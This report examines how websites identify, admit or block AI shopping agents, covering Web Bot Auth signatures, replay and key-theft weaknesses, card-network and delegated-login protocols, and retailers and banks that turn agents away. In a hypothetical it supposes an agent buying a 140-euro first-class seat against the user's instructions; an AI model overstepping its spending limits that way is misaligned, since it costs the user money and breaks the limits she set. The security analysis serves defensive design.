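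The 90% figure is probably roughly right, but it could be too high or too low. The crawler reportedly failed on only 0.07% of domains, which is surprisingly low because lists of popular domains include many that have no website for people to visit. If the survey counted those domains as sites without a policy, the true share for working sites is lower. But the survey presumably also counted rules against training crawlers as AI policies, and such rules don't settle the question about Maria's ticket. The share of sites with a rule for agents like hers may be well below 10%.

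DataDome found that 88.9% of domains disallow GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, in robots.txt. This seems to contradict Maango's result and the 17% of Cloudflare's sites that block training. DataDome may have used an unusual sample, or counted only sites that mention AI crawlers.

Even the biggest sites rarely have clear policies for automated visitors. D3 Research examined the 10,000 highest-ranked domains and could read policy files on 5,577 of them, eCommerceNews reports. It gave 84% of those sites a D or an F, and only 13 an A. The grades depend on D3's idea of a good policy, so its findings about how sites treat agents are more informative. Most sites let agents in without having decided to, and others had broad rules that blocked customers' agents along with training crawlers.

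Some sites block AI crawlers that their own robots.txt permits. A veda.ng census of 50,000 domains found 21,881 whose robots.txt permits AI crawlers, and 21.1% of those refused the crawlers anyway. Veda.ng attributes this to uncoordinated settings, where one person writes the file, another configures the firewall, and neither checks the other's work. Cloudflare now offers its customers a feature that keeps robots.txt in line with their bot settings, as described in *Say it once* (2026).

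### How much of the distrust is a choice?

Sites already distrust unauthenticated agents by default, but inconsistently. Common tools block a visitor that looks automated and isn't on an approved list, but they treat an agent that passes for a person as a person. Refusal is still the exception overall. Sites on Cloudflare's network refused about one in six AI-bot requests in October, and many of those requests came from crawlers. Looking like a bot is what counts against an agent today, and lacking proof of identity matters mainly because the agent then has nothing to offset that impression.

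Site owners seem to have chosen little of this sorting themselves. If nine in ten domains have no policy, then most admissions, and probably many refusals, come from a vendor's settings or from rules that someone wrote with crawlers in mind. Sites can also welcome agents without their owners deciding to. The veda.ng census found 910 domains offering tools for agents to use directly, and on follow-up every one was running the same catalogue search supplied by the same commerce platform.

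Some site owners do choose how to treat automated visitors. Some well-known businesses have turned agents away on purpose, and large companies can write detailed rules. Of the sites on Cloudflare, 17% block training, which suggests that many owners will change a setting when they care about the issue. Keeping a default can also be a decision, since an owner who installs bot protection wants fewer bots and may be content to let Cloudflare or Akamai identify them.

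Site owners can only consider the harm done by blocking agents if they can see it. Akamai finds that sites with permissive settings attract more AI requests, while bots that can't get what they want move on. A railway that blocks agents will therefore see few of them in its statistics, and may conclude that its passengers don't use them.

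## How does an agent prove who runs it?

An honest operator can't do much today about a bad bot score. It can publish the network addresses its agents use, or ask a company like Cloudflare to list it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that network addresses are a poor way to identify software on rented machines. An operator can buy a block of addresses, but that is slow and expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.

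Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote the current draft of Web Bot Auth, the proposed standard for signed requests. The standard doesn't require any earlier contact between the operator and the site.

### Public and private keys

A public-key signature depends on two keys, long numbers that a program generates together. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The agent uses the private key to compute a signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If a single character of the message changes, the signature no longer matches. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

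Any site that can check an agent's password can also use it, so an agent that gave the same password to a thousand sites would let each of them impersonate it. Meunier and Major forbid operators from signing with secrets shared with sites.

### One signed request

Suppose the operator of Maria's agent owns the domain operator.example. It creates a pair of keys and puts the public one in a small file, called a key directory, at a standard location on that domain. The agent then asks the railway for Friday's fares, and adds three headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request:

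```
GET /fares HTTP/1.1
Host: railway.example
Signature-Agent: sig="operator.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796202000; expires=1796202060;
                 keyid="mT4x...";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:Zk9u...:
```

This sample is slightly simplified. A real Signature-Agent header gives a full secure web address, and real signatures are much longer.

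| Part of the request | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The address where the operator publishes its keys |
| Signature-Input | A list of what the agent signed: here the site's name ("@authority") and the Signature-Agent line |
| created, expires | The start and end of the signature's life, in seconds since the beginning of 1970: here 9:00 and 9:01 UTC on December 2, 2026 |
| keyid | A fingerprint of the key, so that the site can pick the right one from the directory |
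| tag | A label for Web Bot Auth signatures |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The agent includes the site's name in what it signs, so a request signed for a railway's site can't be reused at a bank's. The signature also covers its timestamps, so nobody can extend it by changing the expiry time.

When the request arrives, the railway fetches the key directory from operator.example, finds the key with the right fingerprint and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the directory so it doesn't fetch the file again for each of the agent's forty fare pages. A content delivery network can do this for the railway and share the saved keys among its customers.

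The check has three possible results. A request is verified if the signature matches and has not expired, and invalid if it fails either test. It is unverified if the railway can't get the key, for example if the operator's server is down. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat an unverified request as one more signal for their bot management, not as proof of honesty or fraud. An outage at a large operator could leave all its agents unverified at many sites at once, as the sites' saved copies of its key expired.

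Two companies can sign the same request. If Maria's agent rents a browser on someone else's servers, the agent can sign first and the browser company second, with a signature that also covers the agent's. The railway then knows that the browser company forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not whether the agent authorised the browser company to act for it.

### What the railway learns

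A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Meunier and Major leave those judgements to the site.

The railway can identify the company behind a domain only if it already knows who owns that domain. A signature from OpenAI's domain is informative because the railway has heard of OpenAI. If the domain is a week old, the signature can be just as valid, but the railway still doesn't know who is behind it. Meunier and Major also leave users and delegation out of the protocol, and payment companies are building their own checks on top of it.

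The railway can then recognise an operator it has dealt with before. It can count requests from operator.example, slow them down or block them, much as it now does with network addresses. The operator can change its keys without losing its record, because the record is tied to operator.example.

The operator can also abandon the address and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest operators that want sites to recognise them. A reseller that the railway has blocked could return under a new domain the same afternoon, but the new domain would have no good record. This is therefore a serious weakness only for sites that trust any valid signature instead of giving new addresses few privileges.

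Cloudflare says in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) that identity alone doesn't guarantee responsible behaviour, so it now keeps checking whether its verified bots respect robots.txt and slow down when a site returns "429 Too Many Requests".

Most web requests carry no signature. According to Meunier and Major, a site can't tell from a missing signature whether the visitor is a bot, a person or someone trying to avoid detection. They don't require sites to treat unsigned requests differently, and they say the protocol gives sites no grounds to do so. They are right while hardly anyone signs, but sites may see a missing signature differently once most honest agents have one.

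The protocol lets a site ask for a signature. The railway, for example, can answer an unsigned request with "403 Forbidden" and a header that requests one. An agent that understands the header and has a key can then sign the request and try again, but an agent without a key is still refused.

### Copied requests and stolen keys

Someone could copy the sample request, perhaps from a log file or from an intermediary that handles the railway's traffic, and send it again, which engineers call replay. The signature covers the site's name but not the page, so until 9:01 it is valid anywhere on the railway's site, whoever sends it.

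An operator can limit replay by signing more of the request, such as the page's path and the method, which distinguishes reading a page from submitting a form. To protect the form's contents, the agent must also add a fingerprint of them and sign it. Meunier and Major make all of this optional, noting that most automated requests only fetch pages and that a compulsory fingerprint would burden every agent. But the form is the part of Maria's purchase that most needs protection.

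Giving signatures a short lifetime also helps, because a copied request stops working once its signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours, and the signature in their own sample lasts just over three hours. Cloudflare recommends about one minute, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*. With a lifetime that short, an agent's legitimate requests will fail if its clock is a few minutes wrong.

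A site could also require each signature to include a number that the agent never uses again, and reject any number it has already seen. The site's servers would then all need to share an up-to-date record of the numbers. The draft lets sites decide whether to check these numbers, and Cloudflare doesn't, according to the same explainer. Sites that rely on Cloudflare's check therefore depend mostly on signatures expiring quickly.

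Some of Cloudflare's own staff doubted that this was enough. In October 2025, Patton (2025) told the HTTP group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, that he and Jonathan Hoyland were concerned about the mechanism's security. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection between agent and site, so that a copied signature would fail over any other connection. The September 2026 draft does not include this link, which makes the protocol easier to install but still allows a copied signature to be replayed.

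A stolen private key is worse than a copied request, because the thief can sign new requests in the operator's name. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key, so the operator can only remove the key from its directory and wait for each site to fetch the directory again. The sample directory in the draft allows sites to keep a copy for a day, so a thief could go on using the key at some sites for up to a day after its removal.

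Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only remedy that works faster. But these help mainly against copied requests, since a thief with the key can keep making new signatures. A stolen key lets the thief use the operator's reputation, but it doesn't open any user's account, so the thief would still need Maria's login to reach her tickets.

### Registries and agent cards

The Signature-Agent header points a site to the right keys, but a site owner who sees operator.example in the logs still has to work out what it is. That may be manageable for a dozen operators, but not for a million. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes a registry and an agent card.

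A registry is a plain text file of web addresses, each leading to an operator's card or keys. Anyone can write and host one, and a site can import several, just as sites already import other people's lists of network addresses. For example, a library might admit every agent in a registry of academic research agents. A registry normally lists addresses instead of keys, so the site fetches the keys from each operator and picks up any changes. Cloudflare publishes a registry of the bots it trusts.

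*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) describes what an operator can put on its agent's card, including the agent's name, a contact address, the robots.txt rules it follows and the number of requests to expect. Another field, "trigger", shows whether the agent is a fetcher or a crawler. This would help the railway, since Maria's agent would count as a fetcher and one copying all the fares for a company would not.

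But the operator fills in its own card, and nearly every field is optional. A company copying all the fares could call its software a fetcher too. A valid signature on the card would show only that the claim came from the operator. The contact address may be the most useful entry, since a site can test it by sending a message.

Registries could also spread warnings. Under the proposal, a registry's owner can notify subscribers when it removes an entry, so a site could learn about a rogue operator before encountering it. This would give the owner of a popular registry considerable influence over who gets in. The proposal is still rough. The format for request rates is undecided, and the privacy section begins with a placeholder.

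### From proposal to working-group draft

*HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (Meunier, 2025) proposed an early version of the signature method in May 2025. Cloudflare announced it on May 15 alongside a second method, in which the agent identifies itself with a certificate while setting up the encrypted connection. The signature method has attracted far more interest. The IETF held a preliminary session in July, with use cases from the BBC and Cloudflare on the programme, and approved a working group on October 23.

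The charter in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* covers crawlers and AI agents that visit sites meant for people. It excludes identifying users, tracking bots' reputations and detecting bots that don't take part. The group also has to consider the burden on bots and sites and avoid creating "architectural bottlenecks".

Less than two weeks later, at a meeting in Montreal, several participants objected to the drafts and asked what problem the group was trying to solve. According to the IETF minutes (2025), the chairs skipped the detailed proposals and went back to that question. Brian Campbell thought certificates would take fewer resources than signatures. Hoyland warned of impersonation, because anyone can copy an operator's public key to their own address.

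The September draft largely fixes the problem Hoyland raised. The agent now has to sign the address where its keys are, so copying a key to another address doesn't make the agent's requests appear to come from there. A site must also check that a key came from the address in the request, and not accept a key it has seen somewhere else.

Alissa Cooper asked whether sites care about a bot's identity at all or are using it as a proxy for behaviour. She thought it was a poor proxy, a problem that better cryptography won't solve. Eric Rescorla worried about the effect on anonymous browsing. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, conceded that "perhaps we jumped the gun" and that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

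The IETF gave the group three deadlines for sending documents to its steering group, which approves standards. The group missed all of them:

| Document | Deadline | Position in early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for signing requests | April 30, 2026 | First working-group draft on September 1 |
| Standard for information about operators | April 30, 2026 | Nearest candidate is the registry and card proposal, which the group hasn't adopted |
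| Advice on running the system | August 31, 2026 | No document attached to the milestone |

According to the IETF's page for *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), the group adopted its draft on September 1, about four months after it was due to finish one. Adoption means members have agreed to work on the text, and they can still change it. The July agenda gave 40 minutes each to this proposal and to an alternative for anonymous authentication, Rescorla and Barnes's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), so the group is still arguing about the basic approach. It looks unlikely to finish a standard before mid-2027.

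Cloudflare is already working on a problem that Web Bot Auth leaves open. Its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that when an agent visits a site, the site can see the intermediary but not the user. Cloudflare's new control over individual accounts uses a "Hashed User ID", a scrambled label that stands for one user of a shared agent. Rijo reports that a new coalition, whose members are unnamed, is taking agent identity to the IETF. Until the members are known, it is hard to judge how much support the plan has among the companies that run agents.

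### Which agents sign?

Companies began signing requests long before there was a standard. By October 2025, Cloudflare could cite implementations at Vercel, Shopify and Visa. The drawback of adopting early is that the format keeps changing. The September 2026 draft no longer allows agents to send a header in the form Cloudflare published for Shopify in October 2025, although sites may still accept it.

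In August 2025 Cloudflare named the first members of its signed-agent class. They were mostly hosted services, and included browsers that developers rent for their own agents:

| Product | Evidence of signing | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | In Cloudflare's first group, August 2025 | Requests from the hosted agent |
| Browserbase and Anchor Browser | In the same group | Requests from rented browsers |
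| Goose (Block) | In the same group | Requests from an open-source agent that Block designed to run locally |
| Browser Rendering (Cloudflare) | Signing since Cloudflare launched Web Bot Auth | Requests from Cloudflare's rented browsers |
| AgentCore Browser (Amazon) | Signing in public preview, October 2025 | All customers under a single Amazon key |

A site could tell from the signature that a request came from Amazon's service, but not which of Amazon's customers had sent it. Amazon planned to give each customer a separate key once the protocol matured. Until customers have separate keys, a site that wants to block one bad customer by signature has to block them all.

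An agent that signs its requests can still be scored as a bot. Cloudflare always gives its own signed Browser Rendering requests a bot score of 1, the lowest possible. If the railway challenges every request that scores below 30, a signed agent will face the challenge every time unless the railway has also made a rule to admit it.

The 2025 list is a poor guide to late 2026, when different agents dominate. Comet and the Claude extension for Chrome, which made up most of the agent traffic HUMAN Security recorded in August 2026, weren't on it, and Muse didn't exist yet. Their absence from the list doesn't prove that they send unsigned requests today. An agent can also describe itself as Chrome so that pages display properly and still sign its requests, so Arkose's observation that Muse appears as Chrome doesn't prove that Muse's requests are unsigned.

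The best evidence on overall use of signing is Arkose's finding that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions had no verified identity. This is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT Agent's share of about 20% in HUMAN's data, if that agent still signs everything. ChatGPT Agent may be rarer on the sites Arkose protects, or Arkose may require more than a signature to verify an identity. Either way, signing was still far from normal in the summer of 2026.

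Local agents probably have the most trouble signing their requests. A hosted agent's private key can stay on the operator's servers, but a local agent sends its requests from the user's own computer. If every copy of the software contained the same key, somebody would soon extract it. If each copy had its own key, sites could use it to recognise the user across the web, and Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to one person. The operator could keep the key and sign each request remotely, but it would then learn which sites the user visits.

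## How would shops, payment networks and banks check an agent's authority?

A signed request can show the railway which company runs Maria's agent. Before selling the agent a ticket, the railway also has to consider what happens if Maria later denies buying it. When a cardholder disputes an online purchase, her bank can reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. The shop usually bears the loss, but if the buyer passed an extra check by her bank, such as approving the payment in its app, the bank usually bears it instead.

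Chargebacks hurt most where margins are thin. A shop that buys headphones for 54 euros and sells them for 60 makes 6 euros on each sale. If a customer keeps the headphones and gets her money back, the shop loses 54 euros and needs nine more sales to make up for it, not counting fees. A railway loses less from a chargeback if the train had empty seats anyway.

Maria might dispute the ticket because a thief used her card, because her agent bought a first-class seat for 140 euros against her instructions, or because her plans changed. The operator's signature would be valid in all three cases, so the railway and the bank need evidence of what Maria authorised to tell them apart. Card disputes have mostly been about whether the cardholder or an impostor made the purchase, and that question doesn't cover an agent that misread its instructions.

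### A ticket bought through Visa's protocol

Visa (2025) announced its Trusted Agent Protocol on October 14, having developed it with Cloudflare. It builds on Web Bot Auth's signatures but changes who vouches for the keys. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe how it works from Cloudflare's side. Maria's purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The operator registers its agent with Visa, and Visa adds the agent's public key to a directory that Visa hosts.
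2. The agent asks the railway for Friday's fares. It signs the request and includes a tag that marks the visit as browsing, along with a number that it never uses again.
3. Cloudflare, acting for the railway, gets the key from Visa's directory. It checks the signature, the tag and the expiry time, and rejects the request if it has recently seen the same number.
4. The agent picks the 8:12 train for 54 euros and sends a new signed request, this time with the tag for paying. It can also pass on details that identify Maria and her means of payment.
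5. The railway finds Maria's account, fills in the order and sends the payment to its usual payment processor.

Under plain Web Bot Auth, any operator can publish a key, so a valid signature from an unknown domain means little. Under Visa's protocol, a valid signature means Visa has approved the agent. The single-use number also stops anyone from replaying a copied request, which matters because the signature in Lohe and Allen's example lasts an hour.

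The details about Maria identify the customer, which the operator's name does not. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, the guide to its sample code, explains that a shop can use them to recognise a customer or fill in forms. The railway could then treat Maria as a passenger of ten years, even though the request comes from a data centre. It can also specify how it wants the agent to pay. The options include a network token, which is a substitute for the card number that a thief couldn't use elsewhere, and the guest checkout that people use.

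Visa's protocol adds an identity check before whatever payment method the shop already uses. As the payments company Eco points out, it moves no money itself. Visa told VentureBeat that shops could adopt it without writing code, but the guide *For Cloudflare merchants* makes adoption look like more work, with six phases that include a conformance test. Shops also have to enrol separately with the card network.

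Visa's approval of an agent doesn't settle whether the railway should accept a particular order. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the web's new identity systems will let a site identify its visitors but won't show whether it should let them in. Visa's tags add a little by marking whether an agent has come to browse or pay, but the agent chooses the tag, and a thief who had taken over Maria's account with the operator could send an approved agent to pay.

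### Mastercard, Google and OpenAI

Mastercard Agent Pay uses the same kind of signature, and Cloudflare can run the same checks for the shop. But Mastercard keeps its own directory, so an operator whose users carry both kinds of card would presumably need to register twice. American Express also plans to build on Web Bot Auth, according to Lohe and Allen.

Google has focused on recording what the user approved. Its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with signed digital records called mandates. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an open mandate first records the user's limits, and a closed mandate then ties the approval to one final checkout and payment.

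Maria's open mandate could allow one ticket for Friday morning at no more than 60 euros. When the agent finds the 8:12 train for 54 euros, a closed mandate records that purchase. If the agent instead chose the first-class seat, the closed mandate would show 140 euros, which is over the open mandate's limit. The railway could catch this before taking the money, and the bank could find it afterwards.

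This is better evidence than an operator's signature, but it covers only what the mandate contains. If Maria says "Friday" and the agent puts the wrong Friday in the mandate, she may approve it without noticing. The signatures would then prove that she agreed to a ticket she didn't want. That would probably protect the railway in a dispute and leave Maria to complain to the agent's operator.

Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, a companion to AP2 that lets shops and card issuers check a user's approval independently. Google released version 0.2.0 of AP2 in April 2026, according to Eco, and more than 100 organisations have endorsed the protocol. *A curated list of resources for agentic commerce protocols* records that Google donated AP2 that month to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The donation may make AP2 easier for Google's competitors to adopt.

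Google's other protocol, the Universal Commerce Protocol, covers the rest of a purchase, from finding a product to returning it. Google developed it with retailers including Shopify, Target and Walmart. TSG's *Google Takes Agentic Retail into Chat* reports that about 20 payments companies, including Visa and Mastercard, have endorsed it. The protocol can use AP2 for the payment.

OpenAI and Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. Under this protocol, the agent gives the shop a token that works only at that shop and only up to a set amount. The shop charges the token through its own payment provider and remains the seller. A token capped at 54 euros would prevent the 140-euro mistake with Maria's ticket, which is better than having good evidence of it afterwards. But it wouldn't stop the agent from buying a 54-euro ticket for the wrong day.

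This protocol started alongside Instant Checkout, a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT. OpenAI retired the feature in March 2026, after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had adopted it, according to Eco. The protocol survived, and xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol* lists OpenAI, Stripe and Meta as its maintainers. Instant Checkout's failure is a reason not to count partners and endorsements as use.

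The schemes also put their gatekeepers in different places:

| Scheme | Who can take part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Operators that register their agents | Visa |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Operators that register their agents | Mastercard |
| Google's AP2 | Anyone who builds on the open specification | Shops and card issuers, which choose what mandates to accept |
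| Universal Commerce Protocol | Shops and operators that adopt it | Each shop and operator, for its own services |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Anyone who builds on the open specification | Each shop and operator, with OpenAI deciding for ChatGPT |

Visa and Mastercard decide which agents to approve, while OpenAI's power is mainly over shops. RetailWire objects that OpenAI controls which products ChatGPT shows and on what terms merchants take part. A small developer has more reason to worry about Visa and Mastercard than about OpenAI. Visa's introductory page, *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, explains how a merchant can recognise an approved agent, but not how a developer gets one approved.

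An agent outside all five schemes can still pay by card at an ordinary checkout, if the site lets it get there. PPC Land reports that Muse buys things with a card number generated for each transaction. A shop can accept such a number without joining any scheme. Muse can also use Shop Pay on Shopify's stores, under a partnership described in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026). In Europe, Maria's bank will usually ask her to approve an online card payment herself, whichever agent she uses. That check authenticates Maria, and the bank may never learn that an agent filled in the form.

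### A login for agents

A payment protocol doesn't help much when Maria wants her agent to change a booking. Today the agent usually signs in with her password, which lets it do anything she can do. On October 6, 2026, Meta and Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, announced an alternative called the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy". Walmart, Stripe, Shopify and several others joined them.

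The protocol starts with a file on the company's website that lists how agents can connect and what they may do. Maria's agent would read the railway's file and open a guest session, in which it could search for trains without signing in. If the agent needed to see her bookings, it would send her to the railway's sign-in page. She would enter her password there, so the agent wouldn't need to know it. She would also choose whether the agent could only read her account or also make changes. The agent would then have access until Maria or the railway withdrew it.

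The Personal Agent Protocol website presents the protocol as a middle ground between blocking agents and giving them full access. A hotel, for example, could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the user signs in, and require the user's approval for a booking. Each company decides which agents to allow, so the protocol has no central gatekeeper like Visa, but an unknown agent could still be limited to guest sessions at every company.

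Sierra published the first draft of its specification on October 9, earlier than it had promised, and an outside developer had a complete version working within days. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software that gives each user a different identifier at each company, so that companies can't use it to track Maria from one to another. The software also includes an extension for approving important actions. The railway would propose an exact change, and if it then raised the price from 54 to 58 euros, Maria would have to approve the new version.

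Version 1.0 followed on November 13. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reports that the protocol has over 100 design partners, and that the partner logos include OpenAI's and Visa's. Sierra says that every Shopify store now publishes the file automatically, and that Muse looks for one on every site it visits. Companies can also offer finer permissions than reading and writing, such as letting an agent see a customer's orders but not her saved addresses.

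Actual use lags behind. When PyTorchKR checked three Shopify stores on November 17, their files followed version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent built only for the new version couldn't use them. The bank Mercury also used version 0.4. Of the three companies that Sierra named as adopters, Mercury lets agents review transactions and request transfers, which go through the account's usual approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and bookings but is still working on purchases inside the conversation. The lender Synchrony is only exploring what to do.

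The features that matter most for disputed purchases, signed approvals and payments tied to a particular approval, are planned but not yet available. Until they are, the railway may have its own record that Maria approved a ticket, but the protocol gives her bank no signed proof to check. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, similarly criticized the original announcement, arguing that a protocol can determine who gets in without determining who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. Neely also expects most customers to accept whatever permissions the agent or company recommends. If they do, a read-or-write choice will often give the agent more access than it needs.

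### Cloudflare's plan for hosted agents

Personal Agent Protocol works only at companies that adopt it. On November 5, Cloudflare proposed a more general approach for other companies in a post by Bryan Becker, "Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)". Becker describes hosted agents as intermediaries, like the cloud browsers and virtual private networks that came before them.

Rijo says the principle behind the post is that users and sites should keep the same business relationship, and the same responsibilities for security, whether or not the user acts through an agent. If the railway can recognise Maria, offer her a loyalty discount and close her account for fraud when she visits in person, it should be able to do the same when she sends Muse. The operator should also be accountable, since an agent can do things that no person could, such as working around the clock on many tasks at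 once.

Becker lists 14 problems that agents cause and argues that sites bear the losses from nearly all of them, including disputed orders. Cloudflare sells to those sites, so it has an interest in presenting the problem this way. The argument is sound for chargebacks, because the shop usually pays for them. It is less convincing in general, because users also lose when an agent buys the wrong thing or a site blocks the agent.

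The post also proposes four levels of user identity, instead of simply dividing users into known and unknown. A site could then ask for little identification when an agent reads a timetable and much more when it spends money. This would suit most purchases better than demanding full identification on arrival. Sites and operators would also have to agree on what each level means and who vouches for it.

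A coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation plans to take this work to the IETF. It would need a new group or a wider charter for the Web Bot Auth group, which isn't allowed to work on identifying users. That group took more than ten months from its approval to adopt a first draft on a narrower problem, so a finished standard for identifying users looks unlikely before 2028.

Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, the label that lets a site act on one user of a shared agent, is available sooner because it doesn't depend on anyone else's agreement. Cloudflare creates it by scrambling the username a customer enters on a site, and the result is different for each domain. The railway and a shop on another domain would see different labels for Maria, so they couldn't combine their records about her by matching labels.

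The label depends on a username, so it can't help when Maria buys a ticket as a guest. It also doesn't show what she told her agent to do, or whether the person who logged in was really Maria. According to Cloudflare's *Account abuse protection*, only Enterprise customers of the company's bot management can use the feature so far. Most small shops will therefore have to wait, although a few chargebacks could hurt them more than they would hurt a railway.

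### Will payment be the first compulsory check?

Several features of payments favour compulsory authentication. A mistake costs a particular company money, the card networks already set rules for millions of shops, and operators that want to sell shopping services have a reason to register. The networks could also encourage authentication without banning unregistered agents, by protecting shops from some chargebacks when a registered agent makes the purchase. They used a similar incentive in 2015 to get American shops to accept chip cards, when they made the shop or the bank, whichever hadn't upgraded, bear the loss from counterfeit cards.

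Bot management could add to the pressure to register. Lohe and Allen describe plans for a Cloudflare rule that would let agents registered with Visa or Mastercard through a site's other bot defences. A shop that turned it on could keep scoring unregistered agents as before instead of banning them. But a small developer with a working card might be unable to complete purchases for its users because its unregistered agent couldn't reach the payment page.

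A formal requirement at card checkouts is further away. Online shops are used to selling to strangers, and few will want to refuse a valid card because an unfamiliar agent entered the number. The card networks would also struggle to enforce such a rule, because a payment made through an ordinary form may not show whether a person or an agent running on that person's device filled it in. By the end of 2027, at least one major network will probably offer shops better dispute terms for purchases by registered agents. There is perhaps a one in ten chance that card payments from unregistered agents will be generally refused by then.

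Banks and other companies that hold customer accounts may be the first to require agents to use a delegated login, and could do so long before a railway requires one for a single ticket. They already require customers to sign in, so they lose no anonymous sales by demanding proof, and a wrongful transfer can cost far more than a train ticket. Mercury's approach shows how this could work. It lets agents request transfers but not bypass the account's approval rules.

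Competition between the schemes will probably slow any one of them more than it slows authentication itself. If the railway accepted only agents that Visa had approved, it would turn away honest agents registered with Mastercard, so it is more likely to accept several kinds of proof and let its payment provider or content delivery network handle the differences. The schemes also share backers and technology. Meta leads its own protocol with Sierra and helps maintain OpenAI and Stripe's. Shopify and Walmart work with both Google and Meta, and Visa and Mastercard use the same kind of signature.

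Still, supporting several schemes takes work, and supposedly compatible systems can easily fail to connect, as the mismatch between versions of Personal Agent Protocol shows. Large platforms can do that work for their customers, as Shopify did when it published the file for all its stores. Independent shops don't have that help, so the easiest policy for them, for now, is to keep taking cards from anyone whose payment goes through.

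## Which businesses have turned agents away, and does the law support them?

In September and October 2026, several American businesses, including Amazon and the country's biggest bank, closed all or part of their sites to agents, unlike the independent shops that take any valid card. Amazon had already gone to court to keep one agent out, but a federal appeals court ruled against the company in August.

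### Amazon and Muse

Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from shopping on customers' behalf around September 20, less than two weeks after Meta launched it. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency concerns, and that it had first asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from the assistant entirely. Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026).

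A signature would probably have made Muse easier for Amazon to block. The complaint about transparency suggests that Amazon wanted Muse to identify itself more clearly, and Muse does look like an ordinary Chrome browser. But Amazon knew whose agent it was and could recognise it well enough to block it. Amazon also turns away bots that give their names. In November 2025 it disallowed several OpenAI bots in its robots.txt file, as Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) confirmed by checking the file. One was the fetcher ChatGPT-User. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

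Amazon has commercial reasons to keep agents out. Sellers pay it for prominent places in its search results, and advertising has less effect on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* describes the robots.txt change as an attempt to protect that revenue. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026) points out that Amazon also has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which completes purchases on other retailers' sites.

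The security concerns may still be sincere, since an agent with a customer's login could do a lot of damage. But if security were the only problem, Amazon could have set conditions for Muse instead of asking Meta to drop the site.

eBay has used a contract to refuse agents. According to AEI, an American think tank, eBay changed its user agreement to ban "buy-for-me agents". A signature doesn't help an agent if the user has agreed not to send one.

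### Banks, Yelp and Delta

*Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026) summarises an October 17 report in The Verge that more companies were turning agents away. JPMorgan Chase and the brokerage Charles Schwab now block agents from customers' accounts, citing security. The reported blocks cover only accounts, so agents can presumably still read the companies' public pages.

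JPMorgan could use a signature to identify who runs an agent, but not to learn what the customer has allowed it to do. The bank would also need a way for customers to delegate permissions to an agent, which Mercury already offers through the Personal Agent Protocol. JPMorgan and Schwab could adopt something similar, so they may eventually stop refusing agents.

Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, admits only agents whose operators pay for its data licensing programme. Neely calls this "a price list, not a principle". A signature would help Yelp recognise agents whose operators have paid, but it wouldn't help operators that haven't.

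Delta is harder to assess. Owen (2026), in *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work*, writes that the airline is preventing agents from booking tickets. Neely reports the same, but both rely on The Verge, so they count as one source. It is unclear whether Delta detects and blocks agents or just doesn't offer an integration that would let them book. A signature might get an agent past a rule against unidentified software, but it wouldn't help if there is no integration.

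Users also reported new blocks at Cars.com and at Amtrak, the American passenger railway. A user usually can't tell whether a company decided to exclude agents or its bot-management system blocked one by accident.

Meta responded to the blocks on Muse with the same argument as Cloudflare, that blocking an agent means blocking a customer. That should worry a shop with close competitors, but JPMorgan has less reason to worry because few people will move their mortgage to another bank so that an agent can sign in.

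### Walmart and Home Depot

Other large retailers allow agents under certain conditions. On October 21 Walmart introduced its Agent Gateway, which admits agents that Walmart has approved. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes Agent Profiles, which Walmart planned to launch in November. Customers can cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, or choose to approve every order, and the agent never receives their card details.

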